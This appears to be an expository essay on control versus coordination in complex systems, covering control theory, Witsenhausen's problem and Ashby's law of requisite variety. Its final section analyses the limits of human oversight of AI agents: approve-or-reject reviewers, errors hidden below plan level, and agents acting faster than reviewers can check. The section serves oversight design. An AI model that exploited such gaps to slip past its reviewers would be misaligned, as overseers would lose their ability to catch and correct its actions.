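# Controlling and coordinating complex technical systems, and the limits of full controllability

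## What control and coordination mean in complex technical systems

Power grids, air traffic networks, stock exchanges and city streets all combine machines with many people and the rules of the organisations that run them. Engineers and managers try to control such systems by setting a target, measuring how far the system is from it, and intervening. Systems theorists, sociologists and some safety researchers doubt how far this can go. They argue that a system of this size has too many independent parts for anyone to direct, and that the people who depend on it do better to coordinate, which means adjusting to one another. Artificial intelligence has revived this decades-old dispute, because much of the writing on AI safety assumes that people should keep AI systems under control. Much of the disagreement arises because authors define "control" and "coordination" differently.

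### City traffic as a socio-technical system

Road traffic is probably the most familiar example of a socio-technical system, one whose behaviour results from technical parts, people and the rules of organisations acting together. The technical parts are cars, signals and asphalt, but explaining a rush hour also requires knowing about drivers who all have to be at work by nine, a council that sets parking prices, and a bus company that has to keep to a timetable. In *New Perspectives on AI Alignment*, Belliger and Krieger (2023) point out that no one would hold the automobile alone accountable for accidents, congestion and bad roads, and they want people to think about AI the same way.

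A city that wants to influence its traffic needs a feedback loop, the cycle of sensing a system's state, deciding, acting and sensing again. Adelt, Weyer and colleagues (2018), in *Simulation of the Governance of Complex Systems (SimCo)*, built a simple one into a computer model of urban transport. Sensors measure how close each street is to its limits for crowding or pollution. The operator, a short program, does not intervene while the worst reading stays below 60% of the limit. Above 60%, it raises the price of driving on that street step by step, and above 80% it bans cars from the street. When the readings fall, it lifts the ban and lowers the price. Oslo and the German city of Hagen have blocked real roads on the same principle.

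Feedback loops also arise without any operator. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) give the example of algorithms that predict house prices. The predictions affect what people pay, and the new prices feed into the next predictions. A loop like this can amplify a disturbance instead of damping it.

Kolt and colleagues use Herbert Simon's 1962 definition of a complex system as one with many parts that interact in non-simple ways. Even someone who knows all the parts and the laws by which they interact will find it hard to work out what the whole will do. Patterns that nobody designed or directs can appear in the whole, which complexity theorists call emergence.

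A traffic jam without a cause is a good example, and researchers can produce one on demand. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017), Stern, Cui and colleagues put 21 or 22 evenly spaced cars on a single-lane circular track 260 metres around. They told the drivers to behave as in rush hour, following the car ahead and closing any gap that opened. The track had no junctions or bottlenecks, and nobody changed lanes, but in every experiment a stop-and-go wave formed and travelled backwards through the traffic. No driver intended the wave, and inspecting any single car would not reveal it. Whether waves can persist also depends on traffic density. In the simulation described in *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves* (2025), the ring could sustain them only once it held 27 cars.

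The ring also shows why researchers talk about levels. A driver reacts to the car in front, while the wave exists only at the level of the whole ring. In *Governance of complex systems*, the sociologists Weyer, Adelt and Hoffmann (2015) use "level" for any such layering, such as individual and society, town and nation, or shop floor and top management, and they apply the idea to European air traffic. They connect the levels in a cycle. The system's current state limits what each person can do, each person chooses within those limits, and all the choices together produce the next state. Anyone who wants to change the state of the whole, for instance by cutting a city's emissions, usually has to change how individuals behave.

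### Control, coordination and governance

Weyer and colleagues wrote their paper because researchers had argued about "governance" and "control" for decades without agreeing on what either word meant. They define control as intentional intervention in a socio-technical system that aims to produce intended effects. In their definition, control also runs in one direction, from someone who steers to the person or thing they try to steer. It works through incentives, which change the situation of the people being steered but leave them a choice. Incentives range from soft ones, such as a charge for noisy aircraft, to strong ones, such as a ban on them, though people can still defy a ban and accept the consequences.

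This definition of control is more modest than the everyday one, because it does not require the power to force an outcome, or even success. A council that introduces a toll to reduce traffic has exercised control even if every driver pays it and keeps driving. Control of complex systems in this sense clearly happens, since people attempt it all the time, so the serious question is how often the attempts work.

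Weyer and colleagues define coordination as the mutual adjustment of different actors who try to solve a problem together in a way that all of them can accept, with none in a position to direct the others. They borrow an example from the sociologist Max Weber, in which two cyclists riding towards each other avoid a collision. Each watches the other and shifts course a little, and neither gives an order. This spontaneous coordination takes seconds and is almost automatic, and each rider pursues only a private goal. Weyer and colleagues distinguish it from reflexive coordination among negotiators, who think several moves ahead, anticipate how the others will react, and partly want an agreement for its own sake.

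Governance is a particular combination of control and coordination across the levels of a system. Weyer and colleagues expect pure control or pure coordination to be rare. For example, a city's transport policy might begin as a negotiation among political parties, residents and shop owners, lead the council to impose a toll, and end with drivers coordinating with each other at a crossing.

Weyer and colleagues acknowledge that the line between control and coordination is less sharp than the definitions suggest. A cyclist who swerves changes the other cyclist's situation, much as a toll changes a driver's. In both cases, someone pursues a goal by shaping the conditions under which others act. The cases differ in how unequal the relation is in power and resources, so control and coordination are two ends of one scale. If a lorry whose driver means to push through replaces one of the bicycles,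 the encounter moves some way towards control.

Control is judged by how the result compares with the target, while coordination is judged by whether the parties agreed on a solution and on joint measures. Coordination in traffic management could therefore succeed by its own standard while the streets stay jammed. Weyer and colleagues treat agreement as a precondition of good governance, not as an end in itself.

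### Being in control

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who warn about losing control of AI rarely explain what would be lost. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must not be a foregone conclusion, so humanity does not control the sunrise. Success also must not depend on luck, which rules out a plan to win the lottery.

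Chin and colleagues treat control as an ability that a person or group has, while Weyer and colleagues treat it as something that one party does to another. Chin and colleagues' running example is a delivery company that promises its drivers a bonus for meeting a delivery target. Suppose the drivers ignore the bonus and the parcels arrive late. The company has still exercised control as Weyer and colleagues define it, because it intervened intentionally, in one direction and through an incentive, but it is not in control of timely delivery as Chin and colleagues define it, because it cannot reliably achieve the result it intended.

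Chin and colleagues count as "in control" the group of French mathematicians who published under the invented name Nicolas Bourbaki from the 1930s on. The members met regularly, criticised every draft together, and achieved their goal of restating modern mathematics in a rigorous form. In the vocabulary of Weyer and colleagues, however, this looks like coordination among peers rather than control, because no member steered the others.

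Whether someone is in control also depends on the goal and the level of detail considered. Chin and colleagues compare this to a shepherd who can move the flock with the help of a dog but does not direct each sheep at every moment. Likewise, the delivery company can get parcels to their destinations without deciding how each driver takes a corner. By the same reasoning, people can lose control because of AI without any AI system gaining it, if AI disrupts the arrangements they used to reach their goals.

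### Systems without an owner

Unlike the delivery company, which owns its trucks and employs its drivers, some large systems have no single party in charge. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares lost more than 600 points in about ten minutes, a fall worth some 800 billion dollars, and then recovered most of it within minutes. The official inquiry found that this "Flash Crash" began with one hurried sale of futures contracts worth 4.1 billion dollars, and that automated trading programs reacted to the sale and then to one another. *Large-scale Complex IT Systems* (Sommerville, Cliff and colleagues, 2011) attributes the crash to the interaction of programs that different firms managed separately, under conditions that no owner or developer had foreseen, rather than to a software bug.

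Sommerville and colleagues call such an arrangement a coalition of systems. Its members work together, sometimes reluctantly, because each gains from doing so. They may be competitors, they guard their information, and any of them can change its own system or leave without asking the others. Nobody designs the coalition as a whole. It forms when separate systems begin to interact under agreed protocols. By contrast, an air force that joins several existing systems into one larger system decides which systems belong and has some influence over each.

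The standard engineering method is to break a system into parts, build them and join them. Sommerville and colleagues argue that this method presupposes an owner who can settle how the parts should interact, and that a coalition has no such owner. They also distinguish two reasons why a system may be hard to predict. Sometimes it has too many parts and relations for anyone to keep track of, and better tools help with that. In other cases the relations keep changing with use and with the surroundings, so engineers cannot analyse them in advance. Sommerville and colleagues call this second problem inherent complexity, and coalitions of large software systems always have it.

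City traffic falls in between. The cars belong to thousands of people, but the streets have an owner who can charge for their use or close them. Each member of a coalition can also still control its own part. Every trading firm, for example, can rewrite or switch off its own program, but nobody can issue instructions to the whole coalition.

### Three claims about the limits of control

Writers who stress the limits of control tend to slide between three claims:

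1. No complex system is fully controllable.
2. Control works only together with coordination.
3. Only coordination is possible.

These three claims are very different. Full control can be impossible while some partial control remains, so the first claim is compatible with either of the other two. But those two contradict each other, because if control works together with coordination, coordination can't be all there is. *Coping with AI disruption does not mean understanding every algorithm* (Krieger, 2026) shows how easy it is to slide from one claim to another. Krieger wants societies to replace the "dream of control" with a continuing integration of AI into social life, which sounds like the claim that only coordination is possible. But he also calls engineering safeguards, testing and verification necessary, though insufficient, which is much closer to the claim that control and coordination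 need each other.

The claim that full control is impossible has the widest support. Adelt and colleagues describe socio-technical systems as only partly controllable, because the interactions of many actors have effects that are hard to predict. Chin and colleagues, who otherwise defend the idea of control, agree that nobody ever has absolute control, because no goal is certain to be achieved, any feedback loop can fail, no system can counter every disturbance, and people who are delegated work keep some power of their own. Most of these reasons also apply to a system as simple as a thermostat. If "fully" means "with absolute certainty", nothing could count against the claim, and it isn't specific to complex systems. The claim becomes testable once "fully" has a definite standard, such as the ability to move a system from any state to any other, which is roughly what control theorists mean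 by controllability. A system of many independent actors that one party could steer in this way would then be a counterexample.

Weyer and colleagues come closest to claiming that control needs coordination. They assert that governing infrastructure successfully requires getting negotiation, regulation and day-to-day operation right at the same time, and they list the lack of an empirical test as a limitation. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* takes a related position on AI.

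That 2026 paper treats technical alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, as a form of risk control that should complement political and institutional measures and cannot replace them. Evidence against this claim would be a socio-technical system that kept meeting its targets under one-directional control after its members had stopped adjusting to one another. Showing that most working systems combine control with mutual adjustment would not be enough to support the claim, since they might work just as well without combining them.

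The claim that only coordination is possible seems the easiest to refute, because a single reliable success of control would be enough. The ring-road experiment looks like such a success. After the stop-and-go wave had formed, Stern and colleagues switched one car to automatic speed control. The car held a steady speed near the traffic's average and slowed further only when the gap ahead became too short. The wave died down, fuel use fell by up to 40% and traffic flow rose by up to 15%. In one of the experiments, a trained human driver did the same without automation. The other drivers had made no agreement and were instructed not to guess which mode the car was in.

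A defender of coordination can point out that this case involved one goal on one lane with no exits, which is far simpler than a city, and that the controlled car commanded nobody and had an effect only because the drivers behind it adjusted to what it did. The theorists Watson and Brezovec similarly argue that outsiders can perturb a social system but never control it, and they recommend shaping its conditions instead. Chin and colleagues answer that shaping conditions so that the desired result reliably follows is very close to what they call control, and that the disagreement is largely one of framing. If so, the claim that only coordination is possible can't be tested until its defenders say which interventions they would accept as control if they worked.

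## When a system is controllable in the mathematical sense

Control theory, the branch of engineering mathematics that deals with steering systems through their inputs, has an exact standard for full control, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman introduced in the early 1960s. By this standard, the claim that no complex system is fully controllable at first appears wrong, because a network of 77 employees passes the test while a system of two identical machines can fail it.

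### Kalman's test

The standard is easiest to apply to linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes and add up. Control theorists write such a system as

x′ = Ax + Bu

Here x is a list of N numbers that describe the system's state, such as the position and speed of a car, and x′ lists the rate at which each number changes. The matrix A, a square table of numbers, describes how the parts of the system influence one another and themselves. The controller chooses the inputs u, and B describes how strongly each input acts on each part. The system is controllable if some choice of inputs can move it from any state to any other in finite time.

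Kalman's test determines whether a system is controllable without anyone trying out inputs. It places the columns of B, AB, A²B and so on up to Aᴺ⁻¹B side by side in one matrix. The system is controllable exactly when this matrix has rank N, meaning that it contains N columns of which none is a linear combination of the others. Liu and Barabási (2015) explain in *Control Principles of Complex Networks* that B holds the direct effects of the inputs, AB holds their effects after one passage through the system, A²B after two, and that every state the inputs can reach from zero is a linear combination of these columns. If the columns leave out some direction, no input can move the system that way.

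Suppose two units receive the same command, so that B = (1, 1). If the first unit's state grows at rate 1 when left alone and the second's at rate 2, A is the diagonal matrix diag(1, 2) and AB = (1, 2). The columns (1, 1) and (1, 2) are not multiples of each other, so the rank is 2 and the system is controllable. If both units grow at rate 1, A is the identity matrix and AB = (1, 1), so the rank is 1 and the system is not controllable. In this case, subtracting one unit's equation from the other's cancels the command u and leaves an equation that involves only the difference between the units, so the command has no effect on that difference.

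A single command can steer two units to different values if the units change differently on their own. Suppose time moves in steps. At each step the first unit keeps its value, the second doubles, and then the command adds the same amount to both. Both start at 0, and the aim is to bring the second to 1 while the first ends at 0. A command of +1 puts both at 1. At the next step the second doubles to 2, and a command of −1 leaves the first at 0 and the second at 1. If both units had kept their values between commands, they would have stayed equal whatever the commands.

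Controllability means that a system can reach a given state, but the system may not be able to stay there. In the same example, once the first unit is at 0 and the second is at 1, the second doubles again at the next step, and no shared command can hold both units at those values.

Liu and Barabási give the everyday example of balancing a stick on a palm, which passes the test with the position of the hand as the only input. A hub that drives two otherwise passive nodes fails, because the two nodes move in fixed proportion whatever signal enters the hub. Liu and Barabási compare the nodes to two subordinates with the same superior. The hub has too few independent moves to control both. The same kind of shortage underlies requisite variety, the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's condition that a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it must cancel.

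A controller usually has to determine a system's state as well as change it. A system is observable if its outputs over time are enough to work out its initial state. Suppose a gauge shows only the sum of the two units in the stepwise example, and nobody sends commands. If the gauge reads 3 and then 5, the second unit must have added 2 by doubling, so the units started at 1 and 2. If both units kept their values instead, the gauge would read 3 forever, and the readings would never show how the 3 divides between them. Observability is the mathematical dual of controllability, so it can be checked with the same rank test after transposing the matrices.

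### How many nodes it takes to steer a network

Kalman's test is hard to use on a large network. It requires the strength of every link, which researchers rarely know. The high powers of A also contain numbers so large and so small that rounding errors make the result unreliable. Finding the smallest set of nodes that gives full control would mean testing about 2ᴺ combinations.

*Controllability of complex networks* (Liu, Slotine and Barabási, 2011) avoided both problems by using structural controllability, which C.-T. Lin introduced in 1974. It requires knowing only which links exist. If one choice of link strengths makes a network controllable, almost every other choice does too, and the exceptions depend on exact coincidences between the strengths.

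Liu and colleagues proved that the smallest number of "driver nodes", nodes that need an independent input, can be found by solving a standard problem in graph theory called maximum matching. A maximum matching is the largest possible selection of links in which no two links start at the same node or end at the same node. The driver nodes are those at which no selected link ends. If there are none, one input is enough. A chain of nodes therefore needs one driver. A network made up of a hub and many outlying nodes needs almost as many drivers as it has nodes, because only one of the hub's links can be selected.

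They applied the method to 37 real networks, including these:

| Network | Nodes | Share that must be driver nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Gene regulation in yeast (larger map) | 4,441 | 96.5% |
| Ownership among US corporations | 7,253 | 82.0% |
| Texas power grid | 4,889 | 32.5% |
| Mobile phone contacts | 36,595 | 20.4% |
| Trust among prison inmates | 67 | 13.4% |
| Employees of a manufacturing company | 77 | 1.3% (one person) |

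These figures contradicted what Liu and colleagues had thought plausible. They had reasoned that gene networks might have evolved to need few drivers, because gene regulation exists to control cells, and that people might each need separate steering, because they seem to resist control. Driver nodes also tended not to be the nodes with the most links. When Liu and colleagues rewired the networks at random but kept each node's number of incoming and outgoing links, the number of drivers hardly changed. Sparse networks whose nodes differed greatly in their number of links needed the most drivers, while dense networks with evenly spread links needed the fewest.

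### Missing dynamics, effort and nonlinearity

The number of inputs needed depends heavily on what the model leaves out. Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011), in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, accept the mathematics but object that it assumes a node's state stays constant until a neighbour or an input changes it. Real nodes also change on their own. Molecules decay, for example, and a neuron without input returns to its resting activity. Including these dynamics in the network map adds a link from each node to itself. Every node then has a selected link ending at it, and a single input suffices for practically any network, provided its effects can reach every node.

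Cowan and colleagues' short proof extends the two-unit example to a larger system. They set all links between different nodes to zero, give each node a different rate and send one input to all of them. That system passes Kalman's test, and since one choice of strengths works, almost all do. They call the conclusion that one input is enough "neither reasonable nor practical" and do not recommend steering food webs or power grids this way. They take the result as a sign that structural controllability is the wrong tool for the question, and would rather know how close a system comes to being uncontrollable.

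The number of inputs needed to control a network depends on how different its parts are. Liu and Barabási report that if all nodes have the same dynamics of their own, the network needs as many inputs as if they had none. In a fully connected network whose links all have the same strength, every node but one needs its own input, whereas one input is enough if the strengths are independent. Structural analysis treats such equalities as coincidences and ignores them, which is reasonable for genes but less so for machines from the same production line.

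Nearly identical units are almost as troublesome. If the second unit in the stepwise example grows by 1% per step instead of doubling, the system still passes Kalman's test, but reaching 0 and 1 in two steps takes commands of +100 and −100 instead of +1 and −1. Both units have to rise to 100 along the way.

Control theorists measure the effort of steering a system as "control energy", the sum of the squared inputs over time. In *Spectrum of controlling and observing complex networks*, Yan, Tsekenis and colleagues (2015) found that the energy needed to move a system in different directions depends strongly on the number of driver nodes. According to Liu and Barabási, when every node has its own input, the energy for the most demanding direction grows more slowly than the network. With a single driver it grows as eᴺ, where N is the number of nodes, so ten additional nodes multiply it by about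 22,000. They also describe a threshold in the number of inputs below which numerical attempts to steer a network always fail, even though the network is controllable on paper. This is the most damaging objection to the single driver among 77 employees, because that driver may be of no use even though it exists.

Most real systems are also nonlinear. Liu and colleagues argued that linear results still help, since a nonlinear system often behaves like a linear one near a given state. But researchers have looked for an equally general theory of nonlinear controllability since the 1970s, and Liu and Barabási suspect there may not be one. Jiang and Lai (2019), in *Irrelevance of linear controllability to nonlinear dynamical networks*, compared linear and nonlinear control in a gene network and in networks of species that benefit one another. They ranked nodes by their ability to restore the system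 after it had passed a tipping point. Well-connected nodes ranked highest, whereas poorly connected nodes matter most in linear control.

Biologists had meanwhile reprogrammed cells with far fewer inputs than the driver-node count seemed to require. Müller and Schuppert (2011), in *Few inputs can reprogram biological networks*, pointed out that laboratories turn one type of cell into another by adding one to five proteins that regulate genes, although a cell has about 30,000 genes and Liu and colleagues had estimated that roughly 80% of the nodes in gene networks need separate control. In their reply, Liu and colleagues attributed part of the gap to incomplete maps of these networks. If the true number of links were ten times higher, their formula would give about 11% instead of 80%. More importantly here, they argued that full control means being able to reach every conceivable combination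 of gene activity, including those no living cell shows, while reprogramming only moves a cell from one stable state to another. Similarly, an operator who doesn't care about the differences between the nodes around a hub needs to steer only the hub.

### When controllers hold different information

So far, we have assumed that every input is chosen with the same knowledge. In an organisation, or on a power grid with many owners, different people and devices base their decisions on different measurements. *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* (2021) uses the term "information structure" for who knows what about the state of a team, and when. In a classical information structure, all members receive the same information and forget nothing.

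In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen found a very small problem in which dropping this assumption makes a large difference. A system is off its target, zero, by a random amount X₀. The first controller measures X₀ exactly and can shift the system by any amount U₁, with a penalty of k²U₁². The second can then shift the system without penalty, but it measures the new position only through random noise. The goal is to minimise the average of the penalty plus the square of the final distance from zero. This is difficult because the controller with the exact measurement is the one penalised for acting.

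If a single controller with perfect memory faces a linear system with normally distributed noise and squared costs, the best rule is always linear, meaning the response is a fixed multiple of the estimated state. Witsenhausen showed that this is not true for his two controllers. Suppose X₀ has a standard deviation of 5, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and k is 0.2. If the first controller does nothing, the average cost is about 0.962, and the best pair of linear rules lowers it only to 0.960. But if the first controller moves every positive X₀ to +5 and every negative one to −5, which adds about 0.40 to the cost, the second can nearly always tell the two values apart despite the noise and cancel them. The total cost is then less than half that of the best linear rules.

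The first controller's action therefore both moves the state and carries a message about it. *Iterative Source-Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2012) describes this as a "signaling incentive". In *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*, Zhu and Başar (2026) show that the incentive disappears if the second controller also receives the first one's measurement. The first can then do nothing, the second subtracts X₀, and the cost is zero. Without that measurement, nobody has found a formula for the best rules in almost sixty years, although the problem has only two decisions.

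Longer chains are harder because every controller in the middle has to decode its predecessor's signal and encode a new one with the same action. Zhu and Başar required all controllers but the last to follow linear rules, which makes the problem far simpler, and still found three competing solutions for a chain of three. At two levels of initial uncertainty, the best solution switched abruptly from one of the three to another, so a slightly more uncertain starting point can require quite different rules.

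Split information does not always have this effect. Başar (2008) points out that linear rules can remain optimal under the same information structure if the controllers have a different objective. Ho and Chu had already proved that linear rules are optimal whenever each controller knows everything known to the controllers whose actions affect its measurements. Witsenhausen's problem does not meet this condition, because the first controller's action affects what the second measures, but the second does not know what the first knows.

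### Two generators that share a load

In power grids, for example, separate controllers work well without exchanging messages. Generators on an alternating-current grid turn in step and so share one frequency, 50 Hz in Europe. When demand rises, the extra energy comes at first from the generators' rotating masses, which slow down, and the frequency falls. Each generator has a governor that measures the frequency and raises the output in proportion to the fall. The governor's "droop" setting is the fall in frequency, as a percentage of the normal frequency, that would take the generator from zero to full output.

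Suppose a 600 MW generator and a 300 MW generator both have a droop of 4% and enough spare capacity. Since 4% of 50 Hz is 2 Hz, the larger one adds 300 MW for each hertz the frequency falls, and the smaller one adds 150 MW. If demand rises by 90 MW, the generators together add 450 MW per hertz, so the frequency settles 0.2 Hz lower, at 49.8 Hz. The larger generator then supplies 60 MW more and the smaller one 30 MW more. They share the increase in proportion to their size, although neither governor has information about the total rise in demand or about the other generator.

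The generators share the extra load in proportion to their size only if their droop settings match. If the smaller generator had a droop of 2%, it would add 300 MW for each hertz the frequency fell, like the larger one. The frequency would fall by only 0.15 Hz, but each generator would supply an extra 45 MW, which is one and a half times the smaller one's proportional share of 30 MW.

Whether this is control or coordination depends on which relation we look at. Each governor controls its own turbine through an ordinary feedback loop. The relation between the two generators is mutual adjustment, since the output of each affects the frequency to which the other responds, and neither directs the other. In this respect they resemble Weber's two cyclists, except that the cyclists work out who goes where as they meet, while people chose the droop settings long before the demand rose. If the owners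 negotiated the settings, the agreement was coordination and the governors merely carry it out. If a grid operator imposed 4% on everyone, that was control. The generators would behave the same way in both cases, so nobody could tell from the frequency record which had happened.

Droop therefore seems best described as a form of governance, in which people set the rules in advance, by agreement or by order, so that the machines can adjust to each other without further instructions. Droop stops the fall but leaves the frequency at 49.8 Hz, and a central control system soon changes the generators' output targets to bring it back to 50 Hz. Droop also does not regulate voltage, which went out of control in the Iberian blackout of April 2025.

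The generators avoid Witsenhausen's difficulty because they share a signal, the frequency. Once it has settled, it is practically the same at both governors, and it reflects the gap between supply and demand, which is the one thing both need to respond to. Witsenhausen's second controller has no such signal unless the first one creates it.

### What follows for the three claims

Some complex systems are fully controllable by Kalman's standard. A linear network of any size can meet the standard and a system of two identical units can fail it, so complexity does not determine controllability. In practice, steering a large network into every possible state through a few inputs usually takes more effort and precision than anyone has. This limits control less than it seems to, because hardly anyone wants to reach every possible state. A grid operator wants a frequency close to 50 Hz, and a biologist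 wants a particular type of cell.

Witsenhausen's problem gives some support to the claim that control works only together with coordination. When controllers have different information and cannot share it, each needs to know what rule the others follow. For example, the second controller would misread its measurements if it did not expect values of +5 and −5. But a single designer could write both rules, and then nobody would have to negotiate. The claim also cannot hold for every system, because a person balancing a stick has all the information and needs no partner, though it may hold for the large socio-technical systems that Weyer and colleagues had in mind. This mathematics gives no support to the claim that only coordination is possible, since even controllers with different information act to bring a state to a target.

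None of this carries over directly to organisations, although researchers have tried to apply it. *Controlling complex policy problems* (2017) combines the driver-node method with system dynamics, a technique for modelling feedback loops, and applies it to public policy. The method requires a fixed list of state variables and a matrix A that stays the same while someone steers the system. Employees who notice that a manager is steering them may change how they respond, so that A depends on u and even on the u they expect. In the coalitions of systems that Sommerville and colleagues describe, members can also leave, which removes rows and columns from A.

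The manufacturing company shows how misleading a literal reading can be. Its 77 employees have 2,228 links among them, which is dense enough that the calculation gives only one driver. Liu and Barabási note that when the selected links reach every node, any node can serve as the driver. Read literally, this means the receptionist could steer everyone as well as the director could. The calculation doesn't account for who has authority, who knows what, or whether an employee might refuse.

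## How much a controller must be able to do and know

Kalman's test leaves out the disturbances that push a system away from the state it has reached. Ashby's law of requisite variety deals with these, and it limits what an overseer can do. Researchers now often cite the law to argue that people cannot oversee AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks on their own, but the limit is usually weaker than they claim.

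### Ashby's law

Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) describes regulation with a table in which each row is a disturbance, each column is a response, and each cell is the resulting outcome. When a disturbance occurs, the regulator, Ashby's word for whatever counters disturbances, picks a response. Ashby assumes that no outcome occurs twice in the same column, so if the regulator always responded in the same way, every disturbance would lead to a different outcome.

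The law then follows by counting. In a table with r rows and c columns, the regulator picks one cell from each row. Each outcome appears at most c times in the table, so the r chosen cells must contain at least r/c different outcomes.

Suppose a cold store warms by a whole number of degrees from 0 to 11 during a delivery, and its cooling unit can lower the temperature by 0, 4 or 8 degrees. With 12 possible disturbances and 3 responses, at least 12/3 = 4 different outcomes must remain. The unit reaches this minimum if it does nothing after a rise of 0 to 3 degrees, cools by 4 after a rise of 4 to 7, and cools by 8 after a rise of 8 to 11. The store then always ends up 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees too warm.

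A badly designed regulator may not reach the minimum number of outcomes. With settings of 0, 100 and 200 degrees, for example, the unit would also have three responses but would leave 12 outcomes. The law also doesn't measure how bad the outcomes are. With settings of 0, 1 and 2 degrees, the unit could hold the store to four outcomes, but these would be 0, 3, 6 and 9 degrees above the target.

Ashby usually measured variety in logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction, so the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus that of the responses. For the cold store, that is 3.58 − 1.58 = 2 bits, or 4 outcomes. The subtraction works only with logarithms, but Shadab, Cody and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Core and Periphery Precepts in Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, first define variety as a count and then subtract, which would give at least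 12 − 3 = 9 outcomes. Their later version, which uses entropy, avoids the mistake.

Entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty, also takes into account how often each disturbance occurs. Let H(D), H(R) and H(E) be the entropies of the disturbance, the response and the outcome, and let H(D|R) be the uncertainty about the disturbance that remains once the response is known. The assumption about columns now becomes H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R), meaning that for a given response the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. Ashby's proof then takes two steps:

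H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R)

H(R) + H(E|R) = H(R, E) ≤ H(R) + H(E)

The first equation holds because both sides equal the joint entropy of D and R. The last inequality holds because two variables together are never more uncertain than the sum of their separate uncertainties. Combining the two lines and subtracting H(R) gives

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R)

If the disturbance fully determines the response, H(R|D) is zero, and this becomes H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) − H(response).

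When all 12 temperature rises are equally likely, the minimum is again 2 bits. But if one of them accounts for 90% of deliveries and the other 11 share the rest equally, H(D) drops to about 0.8 bits. Four outcomes still occur, but the store ends up at the same temperature after about 92% of deliveries.

The term H(R|D) matters for oversight because a regulator's responses help only to the extent that they depend on the disturbance. The regulator therefore needs information about the disturbance. A regulator that chooses its responses at random has a high H(R), but its H(R|D) is equally high, so the two cancel and it achieves nothing. Ashby concluded that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication.

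He also noted that no experiment could refute the law, since it is a theorem about tables. People can still misapply it to a situation that does not fit the table.

### A reviewer who can only approve or reject

Many companies that use AI agents have a person approve or reject some of the agents' actions. Suppose an agent that pays invoices can choose any of 12 accounts, and a reviewer can only approve or reject each payment. Ashby's minimum of 12/2 = 6 outcomes doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the same response to different actions gives different outcomes. Every rejection has the same immediate result, since no money moves whichever account the agent chose. A reviewer who rejected everything would reduce 12 outcomes to one, so a veto can stop any number of different harmful actions.

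The limit affects the reviewer once the invoice has to be paid. If the agent has chosen the wrong account, the reviewer can stop the payment but can't point out the right one. Picking one of 12 accounts takes about 3.6 bits, and a yes or no supplies at most one. Given more time, yes-or-no answers are enough. If the agent never repeats a proposal, it reaches the right account after at most 11 rejections. Ashby's example is a telephone exchange where a selector tries one line after another. It detects only whether each line is engaged, but it finds a free line if there is one.

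A reviewer also has to be able to see the error. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in a low-level command. For example, the plan may be to delete old backups while the command names the wrong folder. A reviewer who sees only the plan can't reduce this kind of error, however many options they have. The paper recommends measuring how many errors overseers detect, how well and how quickly they intervene, and whether the system recovers, instead of just checking for an approval step.

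### Unused responses and slow ones

Chin and colleagues distinguish between what a system can do, its "intrinsic variety", and what it will do, its "effective variety". For example, a heating system may be powerful enough for a blizzard, but its owner may have capped the power to save fuel. Ashby's law applies to what the system will do. A reviewer who can reject accounts but approves everything out of habit has only one effective response, so all 12 accounts get through. A list of an overseer's powers can badly overstate how much oversight takes place.

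A controller must also respond in time. A thermostat that measures the temperature once a day may let the room freeze between measurements, even if the heater is strong enough. Chin and colleagues mention that in 2014 the Swiss air force flew only during business hours, so Switzerland had to call on France and Italy when an incident occurred outside those hours. Too many disturbances at once can also defeat a controller. A missile defence that can shoot down any single missile may fail against a thousand at the same time.

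AI agents make both problems worse. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that people struggle to oversee agents that act at superhuman speed and scale, especially when the agents interact with one another. A reviewer who needs 30 seconds per action can check 120 an hour. If the agents attempt 6,000 an hour, the reviewer can check 2% of them, and the rest have to wait or go ahead unchecked. Emergency switches and rollbacks don't help with an action that nobody can undo.

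*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a one-off audit is the wrong kind of regulator for a fleet of agents that choose how to reach a goal, since the audit acts once while the agents keep producing new behaviour. The paper presents this as a qualitative application of Ashby's law rather than a proof. That seems right, because an audit that led to strict limits on what the agents can access would keep having an effect after it ended.

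### Whether a regulator must model its system

A regulator can respond before or after something has gone wrong. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, illustrate this with a cow. One centre in its brain increases heat production only after the blood has cooled. But if icy air blows past the cow, its skin senses the cold and its blood temperature rises without falling first. Regulation that waits for an error can never be perfect, because it depends on errors, while regulation that responds to the cause can in principle be perfect but requires knowing what the cause will do.

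Conant and Ashby's title makes a stronger claim about what a regulator must know. They call a regulator optimal if no other regulator could give the outcomes a lower entropy. Suppose a regulator sometimes gives one response and sometimes another in the same state of the system, and the two lead to different outcomes. Shifting some probability to whichever outcome is already more common would lower the entropy, so the regulator is not optimal. All the responses an optimal regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and any one of them would be enough. The simplest optimal regulator thus assigns exactly one response to each state of the system.

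In the theorem, "model" means only such an assignment. The cold store's rule for choosing between 0, 4 and 8 degrees is a model in this sense, and so is a regulator that does the same thing in every state, if that works best. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models, but call these unnecessarily complex.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) object that the original good regulator theorem does not establish what its title claims. They also say that researchers in artificial life have built many machines that perform tasks without any apparent model. In their version, a regulator is good if, from some starting point, it can stay within an acceptable range indefinitely. They prove that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as it senses new things.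 But these beliefs are part of the observer's interpretation, and they may be as trivial as "the environment is somewhere in the acceptable range".

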